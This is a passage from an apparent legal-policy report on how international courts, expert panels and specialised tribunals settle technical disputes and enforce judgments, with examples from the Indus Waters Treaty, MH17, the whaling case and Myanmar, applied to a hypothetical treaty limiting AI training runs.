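Two bodies now assess AI research for governments. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the United Kingdom's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Its full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN General Assembly created the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 to summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects without telling governments what to do.

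| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Scientists, in three working groups | More than 100 experts under a chair | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Governments' role | They approve summaries line by line | Their nominees comment, but the writers decide | The General Assembly appoints the members but does not approve the text line by line |
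| Pace | Every five to seven years | About once a year, with shorter updates | Once a year |

Both AI bodies work much faster than the IPCC, as they have to. Just before the first *International AI Safety Report* came out, Bengio added a note about test results for a new OpenAI model, which had appeared after the writing was finished. The team published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025. If governments had to approve every line, the summary might describe models no longer in use.

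The faster process has a drawback in court, however, because a government can more easily disown a text it has not approved. The United States did not back the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, and in February 2026 it voted against the appointment of the UN panel's members, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. A judge could still find the experts' work convincing, as the ICJ did with the work of UN investigators whom Myanmar had refused to admit. But the judge would have to examine the reports' methods and answer objections to them, which courts largely avoided doing in the climate opinions.

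The parties to an AI treaty could agree in advance that certain findings of a named panel stand unless a party disproves them, as they could with inspectors' measurements. They might ask governments to approve only a short list of technical findings, which would take less time than approving a full summary. The UN panel would be an awkward choice for some disputes, because its mandate excludes military uses of AI. A government could describe the disputed training run as military and argue that the panel's findings did not apply to it.

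Even an assessment that everybody accepted would cover only part of a dispute about one training run. Suppose a treaty forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a state admits that it used 10,000 chips for a run but says it stopped after two days. A general assessment could establish that chips of this type usually perform between 2 × 10^14 and 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. The result then depends on how long they ran:

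| Length of the run | Total FLOP | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Two days | 3.5 × 10^23 to 6.9 × 10^23 | No |
| Ten days | 1.7 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^24 | Yes |

The experts' uncertainty about the chips makes no difference here, because the whole range falls on one side of the limit in each case. The judges need to know whether the run lasted two days or ten, and they can learn that only from evidence from the data centre.

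General assessments would be more useful if the treaty also required governments to take reasonable care, for instance by making developers test their models for dangerous abilities. A court would then have to decide what a careful government should have known at the time. If a widely accepted report had described a danger a year before the training run, the government could not easily claim that it had not known.

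## Whether scientists or specialised chambers should decide

Court-appointed experts and scientific panels can inform judges, but people trained in law still make the decision. Treaty drafters have tried other arrangements, such as setting aside a group of judges for one field, giving specialists a vote, or sending the technical questions to a separate body.

### Chambers of ordinary judges

The ICJ created a Chamber for Environmental Matters in August 1993, soon after Hungary and Slovakia brought their dispute over the Danube to the Court. The Court elected seven of its own judges to the chamber by secret ballot. Under its rules, the Court had to consider the judges' special knowledge, but all of them were lawyers. The chamber could hear a case only if both states asked for it. None did in thirteen years, and in 2006 the Court stopped electing members.

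Chartier's *Chamber for Environmental Matters* collects explanations for why states never used the chamber. Its procedure was much the same as the full Court's, so a state had little reason to give up the other eight judges. States that did want a smaller bench could ask for an ad hoc chamber, which the Court forms for a single case after asking both sides which judges they would like. Canada and the United States had used one for their maritime boundary in 1984. Rosalyn Higgins, the Court's president in 2006, said that states wanted environmental law to remain part of international law as a whole, and pointed out that the Danube and *Pulp Mills* cases had both gone to the full Court. That may be true, but states would probably have avoided the chamber anyway because it offered neither scientists nor a choice of judges.

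Chartier hesitates to call the chamber a failure because the Court had also wanted it to discourage proposals for a separate environmental court, and no such court exists.

The ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, had special chambers for labour and for transport. Technical assessors could sit with the judges in both, but no state ever used either chamber.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber of ITLOS, made up of 11 of the tribunal's 21 judges, has a better legal position. The law of the sea convention sends disputes about deep-sea mining to the chamber, so a claimant does not need the other side's agreement. Yet its only substantial work is the 2011 opinion on sponsoring states. ITLOS's *Advisory Proceedings* lists three requests for opinions, and only the request for that opinion went to the chamber. Companies have so far held contracts to explore the international seabed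 rather than to mine it, so the shortage of cases is not strong evidence against the design.

The chamber's members are lawyers too, and the convention bars them from making many technical choices. Under the text reproduced in IMOA's *Section 5. Settlement of Disputes and Advisory Opinions*, the chamber may not substitute its own discretion for that of the International Seabed Authority or declare the Authority's regulations invalid. If the Authority decided that a mining machine could safely operate 500 metres from a coral field, the chamber could check whether the Authority had exceeded its powers, but could not choose a safer distance.

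### Specialists on the bench

Annex VIII of the same convention goes much further, providing for special arbitration in which scientists may decide disputes about fisheries, the marine environment, marine research and navigation. UN agencies keep lists of specialists for each field, and every state party can nominate two people to each. Each side appoints two of the five arbitrators, preferably from the lists, and the two governments choose the president together. If they cannot agree, the UN Secretary-General chooses. The governments may also ask such a tribunal only to establish the facts, and its findings then bind them unless they agree otherwise.

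States appear never to have used Annex VIII to decide a dispute, so nobody knows how well a panel of marine biologists would interpret a treaty. The annex applies automatically only where both sides have chosen it in advance, and few states have. Another weakness is that each side appoints two of the five arbitrators. If all four side with the governments that chose them, the president is in effect the only neutral scientist and decides alone.

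Assessors, who are experts that sit with the judges but do not vote, are a compromise between having scientists decide and having judges decide alone. Article 289 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a court or tribunal select at least two. Because assessors attend the deliberations, they can correct a judge who misreads a graph, which a written report cannot do. The parties cannot answer advice given in private, but a court could reduce this problem by having assessors put their main points to both sides before the judges deliberate.

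The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023, gives specialists a vote every week. It hears disputes between companies over European patents in 18 countries of the European Union. Its technically qualified judges need a degree and proven expertise in a field of technology, and must also know the relevant law. The usual panels are:

| Panel | Legally qualified judges | Technically qualified judges |
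|---|---|---|
| Local division | 3 | None, or 1 if a party asks or the panel wants one |
| Central division | 2 | 1 |
| Court of Appeal | 3 | 2 |

The court picks the technical judge for each case from a pool organised by subject, so a chemist hears a case about a drug patent and an electrical engineer hears one about a patent for a phone antenna. The parties have no say in the choice. Lawyers always outnumber specialists, so the specialists cannot decide a case without persuading at least one lawyer.

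This works in practice, but patent law suits it unusually well. A patent is invalid if the invention would have been obvious to a person skilled in the field, so the judges have to consider how a specialist would think. Governments also have less at stake, since the parties are mostly companies. Many technical judges work part-time and come from patent practice, so the court has to watch for conflicts of interest. A treaty on a small field would raise the same problem, because most of the people who understand the field may work for the parties.

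### An engineer for the dams and a court for the treaty

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divides the questions instead. It gives India the three eastern rivers of the Indus basin and Pakistan the three western ones, but allows India to build hydroelectric plants on the western rivers upstream of Pakistan. The treaty restricts their design because a dam with a large reservoir or low gates would let India hold water back or release it suddenly.

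Commissioners from the two countries first try to resolve any disagreement. If they fail, differences on a list of technical subjects go to a neutral expert, who must be a highly qualified engineer, and other disputes go to a court of arbitration. According to SCC Online's *Indus Waters Treaty*, the court has seven members. Each government appoints two, and the other three are a chairman, an engineer and an international lawyer. If the governments cannot agree on the engineer, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or the rector of Imperial College London chooses one. The court does not hear appeals against the neutral expert's decisions.

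The system worked for a dispute about the Baglihar dam, which a Swiss engineer decided in 2007. He accepted low gates for flushing out sediment, since modern engineers consider them good practice, and ordered some smaller changes to the design. But in 2013 a court of arbitration, applying the same treaty in a different case, held that India could not lower reservoirs that far to flush sediment at future plants. The engineer had focused on what makes a good dam, while the court gave more weight to protecting Pakistan against Indian control of the water.

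The present dispute concerns two plants, Kishenganga (330 megawatts) and Ratle (850 megawatts). In 2016 India asked for a neutral expert and Pakistan for a court of arbitration, over much the same design features. The World Bank, which has a role in appointing both, paused the two processes. India opened Kishenganga in 2018, before either proceeding began. The Bank let both start in October 2022, but warned that running them together "poses practical and legal challenges", The Tribune reported.

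| | Neutral expert | Court of arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by | India | Pakistan |
| Who decides | Michel Lino, a French dam engineer | Three lawyers, a hydrologist and a river-basin manager |
| Main question | Whether the two designs comply | What the treaty's design limits mean |
| Decisions so far | He is competent (January 2025) | Interpretation (August 2025), storage (May 2026), treaty status and interim measures (August 2026) |

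India considers the court illegal and did not fill its two seats, so the court has only five members. One of the lawyers among them is Awn Al-Khasawneh, who objected in *Pulp Mills* that judges could not settle questions of hydrology on their own.

Pakistan objected to the competence of the neutral expert, Lino. It argued, according to ASIL Insights (2025), that India had copied Pakistan's dispute and removed the legal elements, leaving questions that nobody could answer without interpreting the treaty. Lino held that he could decide all seven of India's points and, according to Saxena's *Indus Waters Dispute*, regarded the interpretation they required as "incidental questions" within his competence. Saxena, a former Indian commissioner, celebrated this as a victory. Pakistan's description of the questions still seems accurate, because an engineer cannot say whether a gate is too low without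 first deciding what the treaty means by "too low".

The rule on storage shows how closely the two are connected. A plant may store some water, called pondage, so that it can generate electricity when demand is highest. Suppose that a river brings 100 cubic metres a second in the dry season. If the plant runs for 12 hours a day, it has to store the water that arrives in the other 12:

100 × 3,600 × 12 = 4.32 million cubic metres

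If the plant's designers assume that it will run for only six hours a day, they need to store 18 hours of flow, or 6.48 million cubic metres. The treaty allows up to twice the pondage required for the plant's dependable output, so assuming shorter operating hours can justify a much larger reservoir.

In May 2026 the court of arbitration decided which assumptions India may use. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's summary, *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026), projections of a plant's capacity and schedule must be "realistic, well-founded, and defensible", must match how India will run the plant, and must not serve to inflate the storage. The court presumes that a schedule complies if the plant supplies power every day at times of peak demand, in line with the system's needs, but India can justify a different schedule with data. As in the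 whaling test, a court checks whether a government's numbers follow from its stated purpose, but here the treaty also sets a ceiling.

Lino has to judge only two particular designs, and even he needed more specialists. In May 2026 he engaged four people from a French engineering firm to model sediment and water flow at Ratle and calculate how much sediment had settled at Kishenganga. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Terms of Reference for Modelling Specialists* (2026) bars them from evaluating the designs, which remains his job. Both governments receive the models, the data and his instructions to the specialists, whom they may question at a meeting. These safeguards are much better than those the ICJ gave the parties when it used unnamed experts. Pakistan accepted the specialists' independence but said they had no experience of designing this type of plant in the Himalayas.

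### What happened when India withdrew

In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan and announced it was holding the treaty "in abeyance". It asked Lino to suspend his work. He refused because one party could then stop and restart the case whenever it liked. India withdrew that summer, and Lino continued the case using India's earlier written submission and Pakistan's reply.

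Under this arrangement, Lino lacked an ordinary court's power to delay construction. Pakistan had asked him to seek India's promise to delay pouring concrete at Ratle's spillway. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Indus Waters Treaty Neutral Expert Proceedings* (2026), he found that the treaty let him control his own procedure but not the construction. He could only warn India that it might later have to modify finished work.

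The court of arbitration filled the gap on 31 August 2026, after first holding unanimously that the treaty remained in force. According to ThePrint's *Indus Waters Treaty & Hague ruling* (2026), the court found that the treaty does not let one side suspend it, and rejected India's other grounds. It held that the terrorism allegations, even if true, would not amount to a material breach of a treaty that deals only with the use of rivers. The court then barred India from concreting Ratle's dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's final decision, which Arab News reported was expected in July 2027. It reasoned that its power to order interim measures extended to protecting the neutral expert's proceedings. India must also report changes to its construction schedule. India rejected the ruling and says the court has no jurisdiction.

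The two bodies have so far mostly complemented each other. The court explained the treaty's general limits, Lino invited comments on that award before applying the limits to the dams, and the court protected his process. But this depended on their restraint, because the treaty has few rules for running both at once. It also took just over six years for either to start. A new treaty with the same division should specify which body goes first, give one of them power over interim measures from the beginning, and require the engineer to follow the court's interpretation.

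In the gas example, a court could first decide whether sterilising instruments for a veterinary clinic counts as an exempt use, and an engineer could then decide how much gas a hospital's sterilisers need. This division would fail if the treaty exempted only "reasonable" use, because neither the court nor the engineer could apply that word without also deciding the other's question.

### Aviation officials first, judges on appeal

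A treaty can also let a specialised organisation decide the whole dispute and leave the court to hear any appeal. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, members take disagreements to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and the loser may appeal to the ICJ.

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. In March 2022 Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, relying on the Chicago Convention's rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. Russia denied responsibility, contested the Council's jurisdiction and left the proceedings in June 2024. In May 2025 the Council found the claims well founded, the first time it had decided the merits of a dispute between states.

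Russia appealed to the ICJ in September 2025. Under the convention, the appeal suspends the Council's decision until the Court rules. The last appeals, over the closure of airspace to Qatari aircraft, took two years, so a judgment on MH17 may not come before late 2027. Those appeals and an earlier one between India and Pakistan concerned only whether the Council had jurisdiction. The judges may therefore have to decide for the first time how far to re-examine the Council's findings of fact.

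The ICJ should not defer to the Council as it might to a panel of missile engineers and crash investigators, because the Council consisted of 36 governments, whose representatives can vote on instructions from home. They did not investigate the crash themselves and relied on evidence that others had gathered, above all in a Dutch-led criminal investigation. The ICJ should give that evidence whatever weight it deserves, but the Council's vote adds little to it. This two-stage design could still be useful if an independent technical body replaced the Council, especially if that body's decision stayed in force during the appeal. A draft treaty on AI gives a council a comparable role at the first stage.

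### The argument for scientific judges

Al-Khasawneh and Simma's complaint in *Pulp Mills* can be turned into an argument for putting scientists on the bench:

1. Some disputes depend on a scientific question that the parties' experts answer differently.
2. To decide such a dispute, judges have to tell which answer has better support.
3. People without scientific training cannot do this reliably.
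4. People trained in the relevant field can do it more reliably.
5. Those who decide a case should be able to answer its decisive questions reliably.
6. At least some of those who decide should therefore be scientists.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is true of only some questions. Lawyers could spot the inconsistencies in Japan's whaling plan, but they had little means of choosing between two models of a river. The fifth needs a qualification. Judges routinely decide medical and engineering cases with experts' help, so reliable advice may be enough if the judges can understand it.

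A court needs scientific knowledge, but it does not quite follow that scientists should vote on its judgments, because a court-appointed expert can provide that knowledge without a vote. The best reason to give scientists a vote is that advisers can be misunderstood or ignored once they have submitted their report, and do not know which point will trouble the judges. But a scientist on the bench may rely on private knowledge that neither party has had a chance to challenge. Requiring specialist judges to disclose such knowledge before the hearing ends would answer most of that objection.

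A stronger objection to a bench made up only of scientists is that these cases mix law and fact. The Baglihar engineer knew more about sediment than the arbitrators who later took a different view, but they disagreed about how much control of a river the treaty gave India. A panel of lawyers and scientists handles such questions better than either profession alone, provided the lawyers explain the rule and the scientists do not replace it with good engineering practice.

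The fourth premise also assumes that the scientist has the right training and no settled position on the question. Whale specialists have disagreed for decades about whether killing whales for research is worthwhile, so a court that appointed one of them as a judge would also be choosing an answer. Appointing two specialists with opposing views would be fairer, though they might only repeat the parties' disagreement among the judges.

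Expertise can also go out of date. A specialist in language models who began a nine-year term at the ICJ in early 2018 would have learned the subject when the largest models had at most a few hundred million parameters, and would still be a judge at the end of 2026. A pool like the patent court's avoids this if it admits new people often and appoints them for single cases, so it would suit AI much better than a permanent scientific judge.

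Finally, states may distrust a bench they did not help choose. Their preference for ad hoc chambers over the ICJ's environmental chamber and India's refusal to recognise the court of arbitration both support this. Letting each side appoint some members helps, and an outside body can fill the other seats when the governments disagree. But the composition of the bench explains only part of India's conduct, because India also withdrew from the neutral expert proceedings that it had itself requested.

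## Whether judgments come in time and whether losing states obey them

When India rejected the Indus ruling in August 2026, the arbitrators could not stop construction at Ratle. The ICJ cannot force a state to comply either, because it has no police and cannot seize a government's property. Its judgments take effect only if the losing state carries them out, willingly or under pressure from other states. A judgment can also come too late to be worth carrying out.

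### The duty to comply

Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, every UN member undertakes to comply with the Court's decision in any case to which it is a party. If the losing state does not carry out a judgment, the winning state may turn to the Security Council. The Council may make recommendations or decide on measures "if it deems necessary", but it is not required to act.

The Council has never used this power, according to *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025). The veto is probably an important reason, since China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block a resolution to protect themselves or an ally. The Council has been more useful when both sides wanted its help. In 1994 it sent observers to watch Libyan troops leave the Aouzou Strip, a border area that the Court had awarded to Chad.

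Garay and colleagues propose a way around the Council. They argue that a state that ignores the Court harms all states, because courts are a main alternative to war, so any state could respond with countermeasures. These are otherwise unlawful acts, such as suspending a trade agreement until the losing state complies. The Court's Statute makes a judgment binding only on the parties, but they answer that other states can still have a right to see it obeyed. Unequal power is a more serious difficulty, since a small country can do little to hurt a large one by cutting trade.

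The World Trade Organization already authorises retaliation, with mixed results. In 1999, after Europe kept its ban on hormone-treated beef, the organisation let the United States impose extra tariffs on $116.8 million of trade a year. Europe kept the ban despite the tariffs.

### Counting how often losers obey

Several scholars have tried to measure compliance with the ICJ's decisions. *Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (Schulte 2004) covers judgments and interim orders from the 1940s to 2002. *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (Paulson 2004) covers 14 judgments. *Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (Llamzon 2007) covers judgments since 1986 where the winning state accused the losing state of disobeying. *Patience and Perseverance* (Webb) classifies the judgments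 from roughly the decade up to 2023.

| Study | Result for final judgments |
|---|---|
| Schulte | Open defiance in only four cases |
| Paulson | Full compliance with about 60%, down from about 80% between 1946 and 1987 |
| Llamzon | Substantial but imperfect compliance with almost all |
| Webb | Five obeyed fully, four partly and four not at all; five required nothing |

The decline from 80% to 60% amounts to only about three cases among 14 judgments. Webb's sample is also small. She counted 20 judgments, but her groups add up to 18. Of the 13 classified judgments that required something of the loser, the loser fully obeyed five (38%) and at least partly obeyed nine (69%).

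The results depend heavily on what counts as obeying. Paulson asked whether the losing state had accepted the judgment as final and reasonably performed its obligations in good faith. Where he found little information and no public complaint, he assumed that it had. Webb classed Uganda as fully compliant after it had paid the Congo the first of five yearly instalments of $65 million. Her other examples of full compliance include Nicaragua's payment of $378,891 to Costa Rica and the Silala judgment, which required almost nothing of Bolivia. These classifications are defensible, but a state's compliance with a judgment that requires little is weak evidence of how it would respond to one that requires much more.

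Some judgments are hard to classify as obeyed or disobeyed. In 1997 the Court told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate over their unfinished dams on the Danube. The talks broke down in 1998, resumed, and had still not produced a settlement two decades later, but each government could say it was negotiating, as the Court had asked.

Webb found much better compliance under the law of the sea convention. States appear to have complied with all but one of 15 final rulings by ITLOS or arbitral tribunals, the exception being the South China Sea award. She suggested that these disputes may be easier because they are often technical and concern a single issue. That is encouraging for technical treaties, but the South China Sea award was also partly technical, and China rejected it because of what was at stake.

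All these figures have a selection problem. *Facing a Blow to Sovereignty* (2018) cites the legal scholar Yuval Shany's objection that states may bring only the cases that are easy to resolve. States also tend to accept a court's jurisdiction where they expect to obey it, and some withdraw when they no longer expect to obey. The figures then leave out the most defiant states, which makes compliance look better than it would if every government had to appear.

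Llamzon found that how a case reached the Court was a poor predictor of whether states obeyed the judgment. This is some evidence against the view of Shigeru Oda, a Japanese judge at the Court, who had argued that states brought there under a general declaration or treaty clause would ignore the result, while states that agreed to submit a particular case would accept it. The finding is encouraging for treaty clauses, which bind states before they know what the dispute will be. But Llamzon's study could not show how a state that refuses jurisdiction altogether would behave if it lost.

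### What Japan did after the whaling judgment

Japan said it would abide by the 2014 judgment and ended JARPA II. Japanese crews killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. They returned in December 2015 under a new research programme, NEWREP-A, and took 333 minke whales in each of the next four seasons. Each season's catch was well below JARPA II's target but more than three times the catch in 2012–13.

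In October 2015 Japan also changed its declaration accepting the Court's general jurisdiction to exclude disputes about research on, or the use of, living resources of the sea. Because the whaling treaty has no clause sending disputes to the Court, Australia could then not challenge the new programme there. Japan left the International Whaling Commission on 30 June 2019, stopped whaling in the Antarctic, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

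Webb counts the whaling case among the four judgments with no compliance, because Japan started new research programmes. This seems too harsh, since the Court's order covered only permits under JARPA II, and Japan obeyed it. Japan also acted lawfully when it left the Commission, because the treaty lets members withdraw.

But the judges had also said they expected Japan to take account of their reasoning before it issued other permits. NEWREP-A was smaller and better explained. In early 2015, however, an expert panel reviewed the plan for the Commission's Scientific Committee and found that Japan had not shown a need to kill whales to meet its objectives.

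It is probably fairest to say that Japan obeyed the order, but nobody established whether NEWREP-A complied with the treaty. Japan made it impossible to bring that question to the Court. Australia still got much of what it wanted, because the Antarctic hunt shrank and then stopped.

### Judgments that were expensive to obey

The United States openly defied the Court in *Nicaragua v. United States*. Nicaragua sued in April 1984 over American support for the Contra rebels and the mining of its harbours. After the Court found that it had jurisdiction, the United States stopped taking part. In June 1986 the Court held that the United States had unlawfully used force, and ordered it to stop and pay compensation. Congress approved another $100 million for the rebels that year.

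Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council. In October 1986, eleven of the fifteen members voted for a resolution calling for full compliance, but the United States vetoed it. Nicaragua's next government, which wanted better relations with Washington, dropped the compensation claim in 1991.

In *Avena*, decided in March 2004, the US federal government tried to obey the ICJ but could not make Texas do so. The United States had failed to tell 51 Mexicans facing the death penalty that they could ask their consulate for help. The ICJ ordered it to review their convictions and sentences but let it choose how. In 2005 President George W. Bush instructed state courts to give effect to the judgment, but the government also withdrew from the protocol under which Mexico had sued. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that neither the ICJ's judgment nor the president's instruction bound Texas.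 Congress could have passed a law making the judgment binding on Texas, but did not. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August, despite a new interim order from the ICJ.

Under international law the United States was still responsible, because a state cannot use its constitution as an excuse. But a government that promises to stop a private company's training run needs a domestic law that lets it do so quickly. Without one, keeping the promise may depend on courts and politicians who did not make it.

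Nigeria eventually obeyed a judgment that was at least as painful. In October 2002, in *Cameroon v. Nigeria*, the Court awarded Cameroon the Bakassi peninsula. Most residents regarded themselves as Nigerian, and the surrounding waters were thought to hold oil. The Court told Nigeria to withdraw its officials and troops "expeditiously and without condition", which Nigeria at first refused to do.

UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up a commission with members from both countries to mark the border, plan the withdrawal and deal with the people affected. After long mediation, the presidents signed an agreement in June 2006. Nigeria withdrew its troops that August and handed over the last of the peninsula two years later.

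In *Why Comply*, Jones (2012) identified four influences on compliance: outside pressure, domestic politics, the content of the judgment, and whether the states need a definite solution. Outside pressure and the need for a definite solution were especially important over Bakassi. Cameroon and Nigeria both wanted to end a costly border conflict, and the UN gave Nigeria a way to withdraw gradually. The United States had much less to gain from obeying the Nicaragua judgment, and could block outside pressure in the Security Council.

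Delay also did Cameroon less harm because the dispute was over land, which it could still take over in 2008. Similarly, Albania's compensation to Britain for the Corfu Channel mines was still worth something even though Albania did not pay it until the 1990s. Delay does much more damage when the disputed activity will soon be over. An order not to carry out an execution, for example, is useless if it comes after the execution.

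### The record of interim orders

An execution led the ICJ to settle whether its interim orders are binding. Arizona planned to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, on 3 March 1999. Germany went to the ICJ the evening before, complaining that nobody had told him of his right to consular help. Within about a day, and without a hearing, the judges ordered the United States to do everything it could to prevent the execution until the case ended. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day the order was issued.

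In its *LaGrand* judgment of June 2001, the Court held that the order had been binding and that the United States had broken it. Because the Statute's wording was ambiguous, the judges relied on the purpose of interim measures, which is to stop one side from destroying the rights in dispute while the case is pending. The measures could not do that if states were free to ignore them.

The ruling settled the law, but compliance did not improve much. Schulte had already found that states complied with interim orders far less often than with judgments. Garay and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that states complied with about half of interim orders and that the share was falling as the Court took on more controversial cases. A Leiden University dataset, *State Compliance with Provisional Measures Orders of the ICJ* (2024), covers orders from 1947 to 2023 and is public, so other researchers can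 check its classifications.

The Court can act quickly, but speed has not guaranteed obedience:

| Case | Request to first order | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *LaGrand* (1999) | About 1 day | Arizona carried out the execution |
| *Jadhav*, India v. Pakistan (2017) | 10 days | Pakistan did not execute the Indian prisoner |
| *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2020) | 73 days | Myanmar issued directives, but attacks on the Rohingya continued |
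| *Ukraine v. Russia* (2022) | 18 days | Russia continued its invasion |

Part of the fall in compliance may come from the kinds of cases brought, rather than from governments respecting the Court less. Ordering Russia to end an invasion is very different from ordering Pakistan to postpone an execution. France also defied the Court as early as 1973, when it refused to stop its nuclear tests. Still, an order to stop a training run that a government thinks vital to its security would resemble the orders about war and weapons more than the one about a prisoner.

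An order can also lose its legal basis. In February 2024 the Court found that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim that Russia's use of force violated the Genocide Convention. Völkerrechtsblog's *When Does the Obligation to Comply with Provisional Measures End* concluded that its order to suspend the invasion had therefore arguably lapsed, although other law still forbade the invasion.

### Myanmar

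The 2020 order required Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts, make sure its forces did not commit them, and preserve evidence. Myanmar also had to report on its compliance after four months and then every six months. Its president issued directives to officials, but Garay and colleagues describe continued attacks, some of which resembled those of 2017.

For years the reports were confidential, so neither journalists nor the Rohingya could compare what Myanmar told the Court with what was happening in Rakhine. The Court then amended its rules, with effect from February 2026. *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026) explains that the public can now read such reports and that the judges may set a deadline for them. A committee of three judges, which the Court created in 2020, helps monitor compliance.

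The International Court of Justice examined Myanmar's conduct under each measure of the order in its judgment of November 2026. The judgment came almost seven years after the order, so it could influence what Myanmar pays or does next but could not protect anyone in the meantime.

It is not yet clear whether Myanmar will obey the judgment itself. *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* reported that the government called the ruling a "great disappointment" the following day. The Court told Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely, restore their property or compensate them, and prosecute suspects where the evidence warrants it. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, Myanmar has two years to report on the property it has restored and the compensation it proposes. PBS News' *Rights groups urge sanctions after ICJ finds Myanmar guilty of genocide* (2026)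 reported that human rights groups have called for sanctions. China or Russia could veto any sanctions in the Security Council.

### Years in court and weeks of training

Most final judgments take years:

| Case | Filing to final judgment or ruling |
|---|---|
| Sandeel arbitration | 6 months |
| *Avena* | 15 months |
| *Whaling in the Antarctic* | 46 months |
| *Pulp Mills* | 47 months |
| *The Gambia v. Myanmar* | 84 months |
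| *Cameroon v. Nigeria* | 102 months |

Written pleadings take up much of this time, and a respondent can add to it by objecting to jurisdiction. Myanmar's objections took about a year and a half. The sandeel case was quick because the trade agreement set a timetable for the arbitrators.

The largest training runs usually take weeks or months. With chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the times would be:

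| Chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 200,000 | 3.5 hours | 72 days |

A developer with 200,000 chips could complete nineteen 72-day training runs in a row in the time the whaling case took. The first model would be badly out of date by the time the court ruled.

A late judgment could still settle what the treaty means, justify penalties, and discourage the next forbidden training run, but it could not reliably undo the first one. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a copy would fit on an ordinary memory stick. A court could order the government to delete the model, but could never be sure that no copy survived.

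### What an order to pause a training run would need

A state seeking a pause would have to meet the Court's usual conditions for interim measures. The treaty must appear to give the Court jurisdiction, the right the state claims must be plausible, and the pause must protect that right. There must also be an urgent risk of irreparable harm before the final judgment.

Irreparable harm would probably be the easiest of these to argue, because pausing a run is much easier to reverse than finishing it. Developers regularly save copies of a model's parameters during training, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a fault. A pause therefore wastes time and money but not the training already done. If a chip costs $2 an hour, leaving 200,000 idle costs $9.6 million a day, or about $290 million for 30 days.

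The respondent would say that the real harm is losing its lead over competitors. It might also suspect that a rival government had sued to bring about that loss. The concern is fair because the Court would have to decide on incomplete evidence, and the harm from losing a lead may be permanent too. The treaty could make the applicant pay for the delay if the run proves lawful. It could also let the developer use the chips for other work under inspection.

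Timing is harder. 200,000 chips would cross a limit of 10^24 FLOP in three and a half hours, so even an order issued within a day, as in *LaGrand*, would come too late to stop them. An order after 18 days, as in the Ukrainian case, would arrive a quarter of the way through a 72-day run, but only if the applicant had discovered the run on its first day. The Court's president can ask the parties not to do anything that would make a later order pointless, as the president did the day after India filed *Jadhav*, but a request is weaker than an order.

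Judges would have more time if the treaty required governments to declare large training runs in advance. With 60 days' notice, another state could object and the judges could rule before the run started. For undeclared runs, the treaty could require an automatic pause once independent inspectors reported good grounds for suspicion, and a court would decide within days whether to lift it. The law of the sea already sets fixed deadlines for some cases. When a state detains a foreign fishing boat, ITLOS can hear a request for the boat's release within about two weeks and must rule within two weeks after the hearing.

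The order itself should leave little room for interpretation. In 2022 the Court told Colombia to stop interfering with Nicaraguan vessels in Nicaraguan waters. Colombia's representatives replied that the judges had never told its navy to leave, Webb recounts. An order simply to "suspend development" of a model would invite the same response. A workable order might require the government to:

- stop every update to the model's parameters at the named sites by a stated hour;
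- save a checkpoint and keep it, with the run's records, under a seal that inspectors can check;
- forbid the developer to continue the run elsewhere;
- report to the Court within 48 hours and let inspectors confirm the report.

The reporting duty is worth writing into the treaty, since the Court does not always impose one. Gapsa (2022) was surprised that the order to Russia contained none, and suggested that the judges may have expected Russia to disobey. A report could not have stopped the invasion, and anyone could see its progress without one. A report would be more useful for a data centre, because idle and busy chips look the same from outside the building.

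The government could still refuse to obey even a precise order. Other parties could discourage refusal if the treaty allowed them to stop selling the country advanced chips until inspectors confirmed the pause. That would put real pressure on a country that imports its chips, but much less on one that makes its own.

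## Which training runs a treaty could forbid, and whether a court could apply the rule

Before a court could order a government to pause a training run, a treaty would have to make that run unlawful. It could limit how much computation a run uses, what the run is for, what the finished model can do, or which techniques the developer uses. Judges would find some of these limits much easier to apply than others:

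| Limit on | Example | What the judges would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | No run above 10^24 FLOP | Which operations count, and how many there were |
| Purpose | Larger runs only for safety research | Why the developer needed a run of that size |
| Capability | No model able to cause a catastrophe | What the model can do, perhaps before it exists |
| Method | Only techniques on an approved list | Whether the code uses anything else |

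The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues uses all four. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both versions are meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

### Limits on quantity

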